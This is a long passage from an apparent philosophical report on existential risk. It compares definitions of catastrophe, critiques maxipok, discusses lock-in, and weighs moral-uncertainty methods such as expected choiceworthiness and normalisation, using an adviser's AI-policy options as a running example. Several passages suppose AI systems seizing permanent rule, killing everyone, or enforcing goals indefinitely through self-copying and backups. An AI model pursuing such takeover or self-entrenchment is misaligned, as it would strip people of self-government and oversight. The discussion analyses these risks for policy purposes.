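Here x is spending on oneself, y is spending on moral aims, f flattens out and g keeps rising at a roughly constant rate. As an invented example, let f(x) = 100 × ln(x) and g(y) = y. The person spends on herself until another unit of money brings her the same satisfaction as a unit spent on moral aims, which happens at x = 100. With a fortune of 200 she gives half of it to moral aims, and with a fortune of a million she gives 99.99 per cent. If the future is rich enough, even people with a weak wish to do good would spend nearly everything on moral aims.

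But a preference that never tails off may not be a moral one. Some people might want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems for their own sake. Many people might each want to be the richest person alive, which only one of them can be. And people who spend their fortunes on moral aims may be wrong about morality. MacAskill and Assadi imagine them building endless temples to a favourite god.

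A defender could answer that people who share their evidence and want to do whatever is right should gradually come to agree. That may be true, but only of people with such an open-ended aim. Someone who simply wants to help cows and someone who simply wants to help chickens could know all the same facts and still want different things.

The second argument is that value has a ceiling, and a fairly low one. One theory of this kind adds up everybody's welfare and passes the total through a function that flattens out:

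V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

If f is the hyperbolic tangent, a total of 3 (in suitable units) already gives 99.5 per cent of the maximum, so a future a thousand times larger could add only another 0.5 per cent. Nearly every decent future would then be almost as good as the best one. Many people find this intuitive. Few would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia, with a hundred billion happy people and no war, for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction.

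But the ceiling has to be at a very convenient height, low enough for most surviving futures to get near it and high enough that today's world isn't near it already. Otherwise there would be little left to gain by protecting the future. A ceiling also makes the value of what people do now depend on how much welfare exists elsewhere, including in ancient societies and any alien civilisations. If that amount is very large, human choices can change the total only slightly. The curve relating welfare to value is almost straight over such small changes, so a person who believes in the ceiling would act much like someone who doesn't.

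Bad futures are a bigger problem for maxipok. Making a wonderful world ten times larger may not make it ten times better, but making a world of torture ten times larger does seem to make it about ten times worse. If there is a limit to how good a future can be but not to how bad, the values of bad futures vary enormously instead of clustering near zero, and making a terrible future less terrible could be worth a great deal. If a common-sense utopia is also near the upper limit, a future that devoted all the roughly 10²² star systems within reach to suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. Even a minuscule chance of that future would make human survival bad in expectation, contrary to what supporters of maxipok believe.

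MacAskill and Assadi find the third argument the hardest to judge. It is that the best way of using resources may produce vastly more value than nearly all the others. They call the best product "valorium", which on some theories might be whatever kind of computation yields the most pleasure per unit of energy. If so, a civilisation that made valorium would have an extremely good future, and any other future would be worth almost nothing by comparison. In their precise version of the claim, ordinary positive uses of resources produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value per unit as the best ones.

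The fact that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless is a tempting but bad reason to accept this conclusion, because people don't arrange matter at random. As the paper points out, almost no arrangement of matter is a working car, yet General Motors reliably makes cars. The conclusion should depend on what future people are *likely* to do.

Evidence about how good human experience can get is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described the moments of bliss that came with his epilepsy in similar terms. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations such as brightness and loudness grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and there are signs that pleasure does too.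 People's preferences also suggest a limit. Most would probably prefer ten years as good as the best moments of their lives to a gamble with a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9 per cent chance of ten neutral years. If so, they don't believe that the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have known.

We can't infer much from this about minds unlike ours. An animal can lose all chance of having offspring within a minute but can't gain anything comparable in that time, which may be why evolution made terrible pain so much easier to produce than great joy. Minds with a different history might have joys as intense as human agony. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about the claim, which seems right given how little evidence there is.

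### Shared futures and uncertain ones

Even if valorium exists, the future might contain a middling amount of it, because several groups could divide up space and only some of them might use their share well. Suppose the groups who make valorium get 30 per cent of the resources and the rest produce nothing of value, so that a surviving future is worth 30 out of 100. If the chance of survival is 90 per cent, raising the valorium-makers' share from 30 to 31 per cent adds 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 to expected value. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 30 = 0.3. The shift in shares does three times as much good, even though it is too small to count as preventing an existential catastrophe.

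Even if the differences among thousands of groups average out, the average depends on which values the settlers bring with them. If people today can change that mix even slightly, they can change the total value of the future. In that case, averaging would not give nearly every surviving future about the same total value, which would make something like Dichotomy true.

Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. Someone who gives 50 per cent credence to futures falling into two clusters and 50 per cent to a smooth spread should expect a fair number of middling futures. However, MacAskill and Assadi point out that if the best futures would be far more valuable in a world where Dichotomy holds, that possibility could dominate the decision even at a low credence.

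Whether they would be more valuable depends on how one puts rival moral views on a common scale, and philosophers disagree about how to do that. Some methods make the stakes much higher if valorium exists. But those methods make the stakes higher still if valorium is a hundred thousand times better than ordinary uses instead of a thousand, and higher again if it is ten billion times better. Unless the adviser's credence drops at least as fast as the stakes rise, the most extreme hypothesis she can think of will determine her advice, so I would not want to defend maxipok this way.

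### Lock-in without catastrophe

Another possible defence of maxipok, which doesn't need Dichotomy, is that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects. On this view, the effects of wars, dictatorships and changes in moral outlook would all fade over thousands of years, and the only lasting thing anyone could do for the future would be to make sure that it happens. MacAskill and Assadi call this view persistence scepticism.

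The argument for maxipok actually supports a different rule, to maximise the chance that civilisation of human origin survives. If AI systems killed everybody and carried on by themselves, that civilisation would still exist, so someone who followed this rule wouldn't work on keeping AI under human control.

Persistence scepticism would also change the scores in the running example. A thorough sceptic would put the probabilities of permanent AI rule, permanent rule by a few and permanent stagnation near zero, because each outcome is defined as permanent. If those probabilities went to open flourishing instead, the central project would score +5, the pause +4 and testing +1 under all three definitions. The definitions conflict in this example only because some outcomes other than extinction might be permanent.

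This is called *lock-in*, which means entering a state that the world is extremely unlikely ever to leave. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is reasonably likely, and at least as likely as extinction. They describe two main ways it could happen. AGI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because software can copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check its current goals against the original. Or groups could divide up space, and that first division could last because stars are so far apart that a defender might hold a star system against a much stronger attacker.

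Temporary power could be enough to start the process. A dictator who is secure for only ten years might use them to secure another twenty, and if AGI arrives in that time, he might never have to leave.

An AI system that enforced a constitution might not do so permanently. It would keep learning about the world, and new knowledge might gradually change how it understood the constitution. Even a small element of chance in its behaviour could, over a very long time, let a society escape. These possibilities make permanence less certain, but not improbable enough to ignore. A sceptic would need to show that nearly every such arrangement eventually fails, and the history of human regimes is weak evidence for that because human rulers couldn't restore themselves from a backup.

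If lock-in is a realistic possibility, people can try to delay it or to improve what gets locked in, and neither requires preventing a catastrophe. The paper's examples include treaties that lapse unless governments renew them, a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and institutions that keep any single country or company from dominating AGI. Forethought proposes that people who care about the long run work on "grand challenges", meaning events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. It adds that reducing existential risk is still just as valuable in absolute terms.

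### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Some of this criticism may be aimed at a claim Bostrom never made. Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, objects that calling maxipok false is a "type error". A heuristic will sometimes give the wrong answer, and it should be judged by how often it guides people well compared with the alternatives. A single case like Strong World Government can't show that maxipok is a bad rule of thumb, though it could refute a universal principle.

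Cotton-Barratt also thinks a weaker form of Dichotomy may be enough. It holds that most possible lock-ins that predictably lead away from the best outcomes would leave the world less than 10 per cent as good as it could otherwise have been. Most harmful lock-ins would then be existential catastrophes, so maxipok would already cover them. He accepts that there are exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

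In the running example, the weaker version would usually put the value of stagnation below 10. The pause would then lose at least 3.8 units, and maxipok with the curtailed-potential definition would correctly favour testing. But Cotton-Barratt offers the 10 per cent figure as an intuition, and a division of resources could produce exceptions of every size. If many likely lock-ins leave the world half as good as it might have been, the rule will often rank interventions wrongly.

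His other complaint is harder to answer. He welcomes MacAskill and Assadi's suggestions for finding better options than those maxipok favours, but says they don't directly argue that pursuing these would do better in expectation than following maxipok. That would probably be hard to show, because Forethought's threshold is 0.1 per cent and nobody can measure the value of the whole future to one part in a thousand. Bostrom made a related point in his 2013 reply, that one can keep weakening a principle until it is almost certainly correct, but it then amounts to "do what is best", which gives no guidance.

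The adviser can use the forecast of five outcomes she already has to check where maxipok is safe. Independent testing makes extinction and permanent AI rule slightly less likely and otherwise leaves institutions much as they were, so ranking it by maxipok leaves out little. The central project, however, determines who will govern. Suppose she counts only extinction as a catastrophe, and values stagnation at 50 and either kind of permanent rule at 0. The project's existential impact is then +3.6 and its trajectory impact is −8.6. Rough numbers are enough for this check. If an option could change how good the future is given survival by about as much as it changes the chance of survival, she shouldn't rank it by maxipok alone.

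Maxipok may still have a political advantage, because people can agree on avoiding ruin more easily than on a positive goal. The United States, China and Russia might all accept limits that keep everyone alive while refusing to discuss which values should shape the next thousand years. This advantage is greatest if catastrophe means extinction. To sign a treaty against permanent disempowerment, a one-party state would have to agree that permanent rule by a small group is a catastrophe. A treaty against curtailed potential would require governments to agree on what the best futures look like.

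## Deciding how much weight each definition gets

The adviser can't use maxipok to rank her options until she picks a definition. If she isn't ready to pick one, she can give each definition a weight, for example 0.4 for the extinction definition and 0.3 each for the disempowerment and curtailed-potential definitions. But people can mean different things by these weights, and a private donor can defend weights that a government can't.

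### What a weight stands for

The simplest reading is that a weight is one person's credence. A weight of 0.4 on the extinction definition means that the adviser thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that this definition identifies what matters. Someone who doubts that there are moral truths can read it as the chance that she would settle on that definition after thinking for as long as she liked.

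A weight can also be the share of a group who hold a view. If four of a foundation's ten board members are certain of the extinction definition, three of the disempowerment definition and three of the curtailed-potential definition, the weights are again 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The weights would be the same if each of the ten members were unsure in those proportions, but then the members should want to hear more arguments, and one good argument might move all of them. Members who are certain don't expect to learn anything, and at least six of them will think the board chose wrongly whatever it does, because each intervention in the running example ranks first under only one definition.

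A weight may also reflect a group's claim to fair representation, regardless of how likely the group's view is to be right. A government might owe a minority some influence over a decision because they have to live with the result, even if every official involved thinks they are mistaken.

A donor spending her own money, for example on independent testing, can usually rely on her own credences without consulting the public. She has less justification for doing so if the grant could affect who governs or which values last. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), Tyler John, who advises philanthropists, described deliberate changes to the long-run future as power grabs by people with particular values. He called this view cynical and oversimplified, but said it was roughly his own.

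An AI laboratory can use its research leaders' credences to choose between safety projects, but it can't justify a decision that endangers outsiders by citing a staff vote, because the staff chose to work there and may own shares.

Governments have the strongest reason to treat weights as claims to representation. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the dominant approach to studying existential risk doesn't represent most people's values. This approach defines existential risk as the loss of very large quantities of value, which is close to the curtailed-potential definition. They trace it to utilitarian, longtermist and transhumanist assumptions (transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits). They also call it undemocratic, because it suits elites who are adding to the risk. If they are right, an official who copied the weights of specialists in the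 field would be imposing a small group's values on everyone else.

But an official who copied the public's weights would also leave some people out. Foreigners and future generations can't vote, and future generations have the most to lose from curtailed potential. She could reserve some weight for them, but somebody would have to guess what they would want.

### What surveys and debates can show

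Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter of the Legal Priorities Project, a research group on law and long-term risks, have studied the ordinary meaning of "existential risk". Courts often read a statute's words in their ordinary sense, so work of this kind could help a judge decide what a law on existential risk covers. But a donor can't learn from it which outcomes matter, because that doesn't depend on how people use the term.

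*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. Participants thought that preventing extinction should be a priority for society and deserved far more resources. A government could reasonably cite this as a reason to spend more on preventing extinction, but it is not a reason to give the extinction definition more weight, because all three definitions count extinction as a catastrophe. To find out which definition people favour, a survey would have to ask about futures in which everyone survives.

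Surveys about AI often combine outcomes that the adviser needs to separate. In one large survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Two researchers might both answer 10 per cent when one is thinking of extinction and the other of people surviving under AI rule.

It is also unclear whether the question covers permanent rule by a few humans. In the running example, someone who excludes such rule would answer 20 per cent at the baseline and 13 per cent with the central project, while someone who includes it would answer 30 and 35 per cent. Although they share a forecast, the first would report that the project reduces the risk and the second that it increases it.

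*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question. Almost all named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. Even if people gave that answer, it wouldn't support the disempowerment definition, because someone can expect loss of control to cause the catastrophe and still think that only everyone dying would count as one.

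Experts in machine learning aren't necessarily experts on catastrophe either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. That is a reason to be careful with their forecasts. They also have no special authority on the value of self-government.

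The debate closest to the adviser's problem took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to use evidence to do the most good they can. From 17 to 23 March 2025, users could place their avatars on an axis from "strong disagree" to "strong agree" to show whether they thought that, "on the margin", it is better to reduce the chance of "our" extinction than to increase the value of futures where we survive. They could also attach a comment (Tremlett 2025, *Announcing*). Commenters ranged from one end of the axis to the other. Participants were volunteers from one community, so their votes can't show how the public divides.

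Even within that community, the votes are hard to convert into weights. A footnote defined "our" as all intelligent life that originates on Earth. One user estimated the risk of extinction this century at much less than 1 per cent, partly because it wouldn't count as extinction if AI systems survived. William MacAskill put it at perhaps 1 to 5 per cent, counting any event after which all intelligent life from Earth would eventually die out. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, put it at about 90 per cent unless governments enforce a global moratorium. He expected misaligned AI to wipe out the biosphere, and he didn't think the AI left behind would count as life or matter morally. Tremlett, who organised the debate, replied that he had never meant a world of unconscious machines to count as survival. So the three estimates reflect different ideas of what extinction is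 as well as different forecasts.

The phrase "on the margin" causes another problem, because it asks where extra effort would do most good. MacAskill argued that work on better futures should get more attention because so few people do it, whereas most people already want to avoid dying. The US government values preventing one death at around $10 million. If each American faces a 0.1 per cent risk of death, the country should on this basis be willing to pay more than $1 trillion to remove it:

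0.001 × 340 million people × $10 million ≈ $3.4 trillion

Tremlett doubted that a figure meant for much smaller trade-offs could be applied to one this large. It can't be used to weight extinction, because the sum would be the same for a plague that killed every American and no one else. MacAskill's argument shows that somebody could consider extinction the worst outcome and still vote for work on better futures, because plenty of other people want to prevent extinction.

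Even if a perfect survey found that 70 per cent of people favoured the extinction definition, that would not show the definition was right. Most of them might never have thought about a comfortable future under permanent rulers, and majorities have been wrong about moral questions before. An adviser has some reason to become less sure of her view if many careful people reject it, provided they didn't all get their opinion from the same few books. But if her weights are meant to represent the public, the survey matters directly, because she is trying to reflect people's views whether or not they are correct.

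### Acting on the favourite

Once she has weights, the simplest rule is to act on the definition with the largest weight and ignore the others. Philosophers call this "my favourite theory". It doesn't require her to compare how bad extinction would be with how bad losing control would be. A defender could add that anyone who has to act should act on the view she thinks most likely to be right.

At weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the favourite is the extinction definition, so she would choose the central project, even though she has 60 per cent credence in definitions under which it is worse than doing nothing. A doctor might similarly think that a patient has a 40 per cent chance of one disease and a 30 per cent chance of each of two others. Few doctors would prescribe a drug that helps with the most likely disease but does equal harm if the patient has either of the others, when a milder drug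 helps a little with all three.

The rule also ignores how much harm the project would do. If the project raised the risk of a few people ruling permanently to 67 per cent instead of 22, with the extra 45 points taken from the probability of open flourishing, it would score −50 under both of the other definitions, and the rule would still select it. Yet a tiny change in credence can reverse the choice. With a credence of 0.34 in the extinction definition and 0.33 in each of the others, she would choose the central project, but if 0.01 moved from the extinction definition to the disempowerment definition, she would choose the pause.

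Less obviously, the favourite depends on how she divides up the definitions. Each of the three covers several distinct views. People who accept the extinction definition can disagree about whether machines that feel nothing could count as humanity's successors, as Colbourn's opponents in the debate might. The threshold for curtailed potential could be a half or a tenth of what was possible. For disempowerment, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three mechanisms that Bales distinguished in 2024: AI systems exercise power over people (domination), undermine people's ability to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the key role in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). Someone might regard domination as a catastrophe but accept disenfranchisement.

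In the table below, the adviser keeps the same total credence in each of the three families of views and changes only which families she splits.

| Extinction | Disempowerment | Curtailed potential | Favourite | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | extinction | central project |
| 0.2 + 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.15 + 0.15 | disempowerment | long pause |
| 0.2 + 0.2 | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 | 0.3 | curtailed potential | independent testing |

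So she can make any of the three interventions win without changing her mind about anything. Merging definitions can also change which one wins. If she combined the disempowerment and curtailed-potential definitions into the view that "survival isn't enough", that view would have a weight of 0.6, and the central project would lose.

One possible repair is to treat two definitions as the same whenever they give every option the same score. The two versions of the extinction definition might give the same scores to the central project, the pause and testing, and so count as one definition with a weight of 0.4. But suppose a colleague then proposes a fourth option, a programme to ensure that any machines that replace humanity can feel. The two versions would score this programme differently, so they would count as separate definitions with weights of 0.2 each. The extinction definition would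 no longer be the favourite, and the central project would no longer rank first, because of an unrelated proposal that she might not want to fund. Weighted averaging avoids this problem because, when two versions of a definition give an option the same score, their contributions add up to what the undivided definition would have contributed.

### A procedure for setting weights

The adviser should write down her list of definitions before anyone scores the options. Otherwise a colleague who likes the pause could split extinction into two definitions to give it more weight. If she has to split a definition later, the new versions should share the weight of the old one, so that the other definitions keep theirs. The list should also include "none of these", because some people don't think extinction is bad in itself. The running example gives that entry zero weight to keep the arithmetic simple.

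To find her credence in a definition, she can compare it with a lottery. She imagines a prize that she wins if long reflection would lead her to accept the extinction definition, and asks whether she would rather have that bet or a 20 per cent chance of the same prize. If she prefers the bet, she raises the lottery's chance to 30 per cent, then 40, and so on, until she clearly prefers the lottery. Her range is the set of chances at which she can't say which she prefers. She should hold the facts fixed while she does this. In the debate, MacAskill and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen leaned different ways on whether lock-in is likelier than extinction this century, but the likelihood of each outcome belongs in the forecast.

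Suppose her ranges are 0.3 to 0.5 for the extinction definition and 0.2 to 0.4 for each of the others, with the three weights adding up to 1. Any of the definitions could then be the favourite, so "my favourite theory" gives her no stable answer. She can still put bounds on the risk of doing harm. Her credence that the central project is worse than doing nothing is between 0.5 and 0.7, and for the pause it is between 0.2 and 0.4. For testing it is zero, as long as her forecast is right. If even these ranges seem arbitrary to her, she can use a method that needs no weights.

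She should also record who set each range, when, and whether it stands for a credence, a share of a group or a claim to representation. If several people contributed, she should record their answers separately, because an average of 0.4 could come from a group who all said 0.4 or from one divided between 0.1 and 0.7. She should also note any interests they have in the result. A minister reading the final ranking would want to know, for example, if the person who argued for a high weight on extinction also hoped to run the central project.

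## Averaging across definitions: maximising expected choiceworthiness

Once the adviser has weights for the three definitions, she can use them to average the scores. She multiplies each option's score under a definition by that definition's weight, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. Philosophers call this *maximising expected choiceworthiness*, or MEC. *Choiceworthiness* is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, according to some moral view. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend the rule for cases where people can compare those strengths from one view to another. For an option x and any number of views,

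expected choiceworthiness of x = p₁ × C₁(x) + p₂ × C₂(x) + … + pₙ × Cₙ(x)

where p₁ is her credence in the first view and C₁(x) is how choiceworthy x is if that view is right. In the running example, the scores stand in for choiceworthiness. At weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 the sums are:

| Option | Extinction (× 0.4) | Disempowerment (× 0.3) | Curtailed potential (× 0.3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
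| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Central project | +2.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Long pause | +1.6 | +2.1 | −1.5 | **+2.2** |
| Independent testing | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +1.6 |

The pause ranks first. The central project ranks below doing nothing, although she would have chosen it at these same weights by acting only on her favourite definition.

The pause's lead over testing is fragile. Let c be the weight on curtailed potential, and split the rest equally between the other two definitions. The totals are then

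long pause = 5.5 − 10.5c
independent testing = 1.5 + 0.5c

and testing overtakes the pause once c passes 4/11, or about 0.36. The adviser's range for this weight was 0.2 to 0.4, so she can't say which of the two should win. She can rule out the central project, though. It beats the pause only if extinction has more than twelve times the weight of disempowerment, and it beats testing only if extinction has more than 7/11 of the total. Her ranges don't come close to either.

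### One graded scale in place of three definitions

All three definitions count extinction as a catastrophe, so in the average each percentage point of it costs 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1. Permanent rule, whether by AI systems or by a few humans, is a catastrophe under two of them and costs 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 a point. Stagnation is a catastrophe only under the curtailed-potential definition and costs 0.3. The adviser could therefore have skipped the three columns and worked straight from the forecast. The pause removes 4 points of extinction and 3 of AI rule, and adds 12 of stagnation:

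4 × 1 + 3 × 0.6 − 12 × 0.3 = +2.2

So averaging replaces the three definitions with a single one, under which catastrophes come in degrees. Someone certain that permanent rule is 60 per cent as bad as extinction, and stagnation 30 per cent as bad, would rank the options the same way.

She can use this to check her weights. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, she should be indifferent between cutting extinction risk by three points, the risk of permanent dictatorship by five, and the risk of stagnation by ten. If those trade-offs seem absurd to her, either the weights don't match what she thinks or she doesn't want to average.

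Permanent rule can't score worse than extinction on this scale, whatever weights the three definitions get, because every definition that counts permanent rule as a catastrophe also counts extinction. Anyone who thinks an endless, brutal tyranny would be worse than extinction has to add a fourth view.

### Doubt about values and doubt about facts

The main argument for averaging is that it is already the standard way of handling doubt about facts. Under expected utility theory, the usual account of rational choice under uncertainty, people weight the value of each possible result by its probability. MacAskill and Ord observe that this rule is the same whether the doubt concerns biology or economics, and it would be odd if moral doubt alone needed a different one.

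It makes sense to assign a probability to a moral claim, such as that losing control forever is a disaster in itself, even though chance doesn't determine whether it is true. The same goes for mathematical claims. The thousandth decimal digit of π is either a 7 or not, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still give about 10 per cent credence to its being a 7, and should pay up to $1 for a bet that returns $10 if it is.

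In another of their examples, which also appears in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, Sophie is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is sure that eating a person would be wrong, but unsure whether chickens are persons in the morally relevant sense. She can't tell whether her doubt is factual (what chickens can experience) or moral (which experiences make something a person). If the two kinds of doubt required different rules, she might have to work hard to find out which kind she had before she could decide.

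The adviser can be in Sophie's position when she thinks about a comfortable world under AI rule. She should still separate her forecast from her values, to avoid counting a doubt twice. But if she averages over both, mistaking a doubt about one for a doubt about the other needn't change her advice.

Averaging can also select an option that isn't the best on any view. MacAskill and Ord imagine a doctor, Susan, with one vial of a drug and two dying patients, Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. If Anne gets all of it, her welfare will be 50. If Charlotte gets all of it, hers will be 100. If Susan splits the drug, each will have 49. Susan gives equal credence to the view that a chimpanzee's welfare counts as much as a human's and the view that it counts for nothing. Giving everything to either patient has an expected value of 50, while splitting the drug has an expected value of 0.5 ×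 98 + 0.5 × 49 = 73.5. If Susan splits it, she is certain that some other choice would have been slightly better, but most people would call the other two choices reckless.

A rule that looks only at credences can do worse than miss such compromises. Suppose that somebody always picks the option most likely to be right. MacAskill and Ord give an example with three views, each with about a third of her credence:

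| View | Option A | Option B | Option C | Option A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| View 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| View 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

She would swap A for B, which is better on two of the three views. For the same reason, she would swap B for C, and then C for A′. But A′ is worse than A on every view. Someone who averaged would have kept A, which has a mean of 3.

*Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty* (Hänni and Popper, 2023) derives weighted sums differently, from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi first proved about societies. Suppose that each view ranks gambles consistently, that the decision-maker does too, and that she adopts any preference all the views share. Her choices must then maximise some weighted sum of the views, with no negative weights. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Acting only on a favourite view also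 meets these conditions, with a weight of 1 on that view and 0 on the others. So the reason for using credences as the weights is still the comparison with facts.

That comparison doesn't commit anyone to a plain average. MacAskill and Ord claim only that whatever rule is right for facts is right for values, and they are open to the philosopher Lara Buchak's proposal that a rational person may give extra weight to bad results. As an illustration, let the adviser start from an option's worst score and weight each improvement on it by the *square* of the probability of getting at least that much. If she applies this caution only to the definitions, at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the totals are

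long pause = −5 + 0.7² × 9 + 0.3² × 3 = −0.32
independent testing = 1 + 0.6² × 1 = +1.36

and testing wins. The 30 per cent credence that the pause does serious harm now matters more than it did in the plain average.

### Whether the definitions share a scale

An average makes sense only if the numbers are in the same units. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, think the analogy between moral and factual uncertainty is weakest here. A gambler can count every result in dollars, but rival moral views don't come with a common unit. Some acts are forbidden on an absolutist view, while one form of utilitarianism ranks outcomes as better or worse without forbidding or permitting anything. It is hard to see what would make a unit of wrongness on the first view equal to a unit of badness on the second.

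If a view ranks gambles consistently, we can represent it with numbers, but the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying all of a view's numbers by ten doesn't change its ranking, but it gives the view ten times as much weight in an average. Economists face the same problem when they compare different people's preferences. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) explain in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that we can't tell from two people's preferences alone that the difference between coffee and tea matters twice as much to Alice as the difference between beer and vodka does to Bob.

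MacAskill and Ord accept that some views may be impossible to compare, and they don't recommend averaging over those. But they insist that others are easy to compare. For example, utilitarianism and a variant that counts everybody's welfare except Richard Nixon's assign the same value to everyone else's welfare, so anybody can put the two views on one scale.

The three definitions of catastrophe look more like the Nixon case than like the conflict between absolutism and utilitarianism. They differ over which outcomes to include, but all three include extinction. An adviser can therefore assume that extinction is equally bad whichever definition is right, and that any other outcome a definition includes is as bad as extinction. The raw scores already rest on this assumption, since they weight a percentage point of catastrophe equally on every definition.

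Not everyone who holds these definitions would accept it. Someone might favour the curtailed-potential definition because she thinks the best futures would be a thousand times better than a common-sense utopia. She would see extinction as a far greater loss than someone who expects a pleasant future of modest size would, and she would want to multiply her whole column by a large number. The two would then disagree about the size of the loss as well as which outcomes count as catastrophes.

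Nor does it always help to look for something on which two views agree. *Moral Uncertainty* compares utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Annie and Betty will each live nine more years if they get a drug. Both views imply that saving the two of them is twice as good as saving one, so it seems natural to treat the value of saving the second person as equal on both. Suppose that the prioritarian measures the goodness of a life by the square root of its length:

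- If the women are 16, saving the second is worth √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian and 25 − 16 = 9 to the utilitarian, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units.
- If they are 64, it is worth √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54 to the prioritarian and still 9 to the utilitarian, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17.

The exchange rate depends on which pair of lives one picks, and neither pair has a better claim than the other.

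### Ways of setting a common scale

If the views don't supply a scale, the adviser can impose one. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists the obvious methods, each of which makes every view agree on one quantity:

- Range: the distance between the best possible outcome and the worst.
- Best-to-zero: the distance between the best possible outcome and one with no value. (There is also a worst-to-zero version.)
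- Variance: how widely the values of outcomes spread around their average.
- A shared standard: the distance between two particular outcomes, such as the actual world and the same world with one more stubbed toe.

She also has to decide what to measure the range over. If she uses the five outcomes in the forecast, every definition has the same range, because each divides them into catastrophes and everything else. The raw scores then need no adjustment.

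The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed measuring the range only over the available options. Under the extinction definition, the four options' scores run from 0 to +5, a range of 5. Under the disempowerment definition they run from −5 to +7, a range of 12, and under the curtailed-potential definition from −5 to +2, a range of 7. Lockhart's rule amounts to dividing each column by its range before averaging.

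The table below shows the results of applying several methods to the four options, with weights of 0.325, 0.325 and 0.35. In the best-to-zero row, doing nothing is the zero point. The units differ between rows, so values can be compared only within a row.

| Method | Central project | Long pause | Independent testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −1.75 | **+1.83** | +1.68 |
| Range | −0.06 | +0.20 | **+0.22** |
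| Best-to-zero | −0.78 | −0.29 | **+0.51** |
| Variance (dividing by the standard deviation) | −0.16 | **+0.59** | +0.54 |

The pause leads on raw scores, but range normalisation puts testing ahead because it shrinks the disempowerment column the most, and much of the pause's lead comes from that column. The best-to-zero method has a larger effect. No option can gain more than 2 points under the curtailed-potential definition, so the method counts 2 points as one unit, and the pause's −5 becomes −2.5.

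Lockhart defended the range rule as a principle of fair competition, like giving each voter one vote however strongly they feel. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objected that the choice of range is arbitrary, since one could just as well equalise the distance between the best option and the average one. *Moral Uncertainty* and *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* both try to answer this objection by asking which method gives every view "equal say", and conclude that equalising variance does. Variance is an improvement on range because it depends on all the options, not only the best and worst.

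Sepielli also doubts that fairness matters here, because theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly. The strength of this objection depends on what the weights represent. Equal say is reasonable to want if they represent the claims of groups of citizens, but if they are one person's credences, it can discard what she knows about the stakes. Suppose she has 55 per cent credence in a view on which option A is barely better than B, and 45 per cent in a view on which B is enormously better. With only two options, the range rule scales both differences to the same size and recommends A. This ignores the stakes, which is also why acting on a favourite definition looked reckless.

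### The hopeless grant application

Scaling by the available options has another awkward result. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes Abdullah, who runs a grant programme and has four applications. He is unsure whether the welfare of all sentient animals counts or only human welfare.

| Application | All animals count | Only humans count |
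|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease that mainly affects humans | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Including the migraine research can change which of the other options wins, even though nobody would fund it because it is worse than cash transfers on both views and no better than the leaflets on either. We give each view half the weight and use the range rule. Without the migraine research, each view's values span 10 points, and the averages are 0.5 for cash transfers, 0.5 for leaflets and 0.7 for disease eradication. With it, the values in the first column span 70 points. Eradication's 5-point advantage over cash transfers in that column shrinks from half of the range to a fourteenth, and cash transfers win by 0.93 to 0.91.

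The running example also has a hopeless option, doing nothing, which the adviser ruled out at the start because testing beats it under every definition. If she now leaves it out of the range calculation, the extinction scores run from +1 to +5 instead of 0 to +5. This change puts the pause back ahead of testing at weights of 0.325, 0.325 and 0.35.

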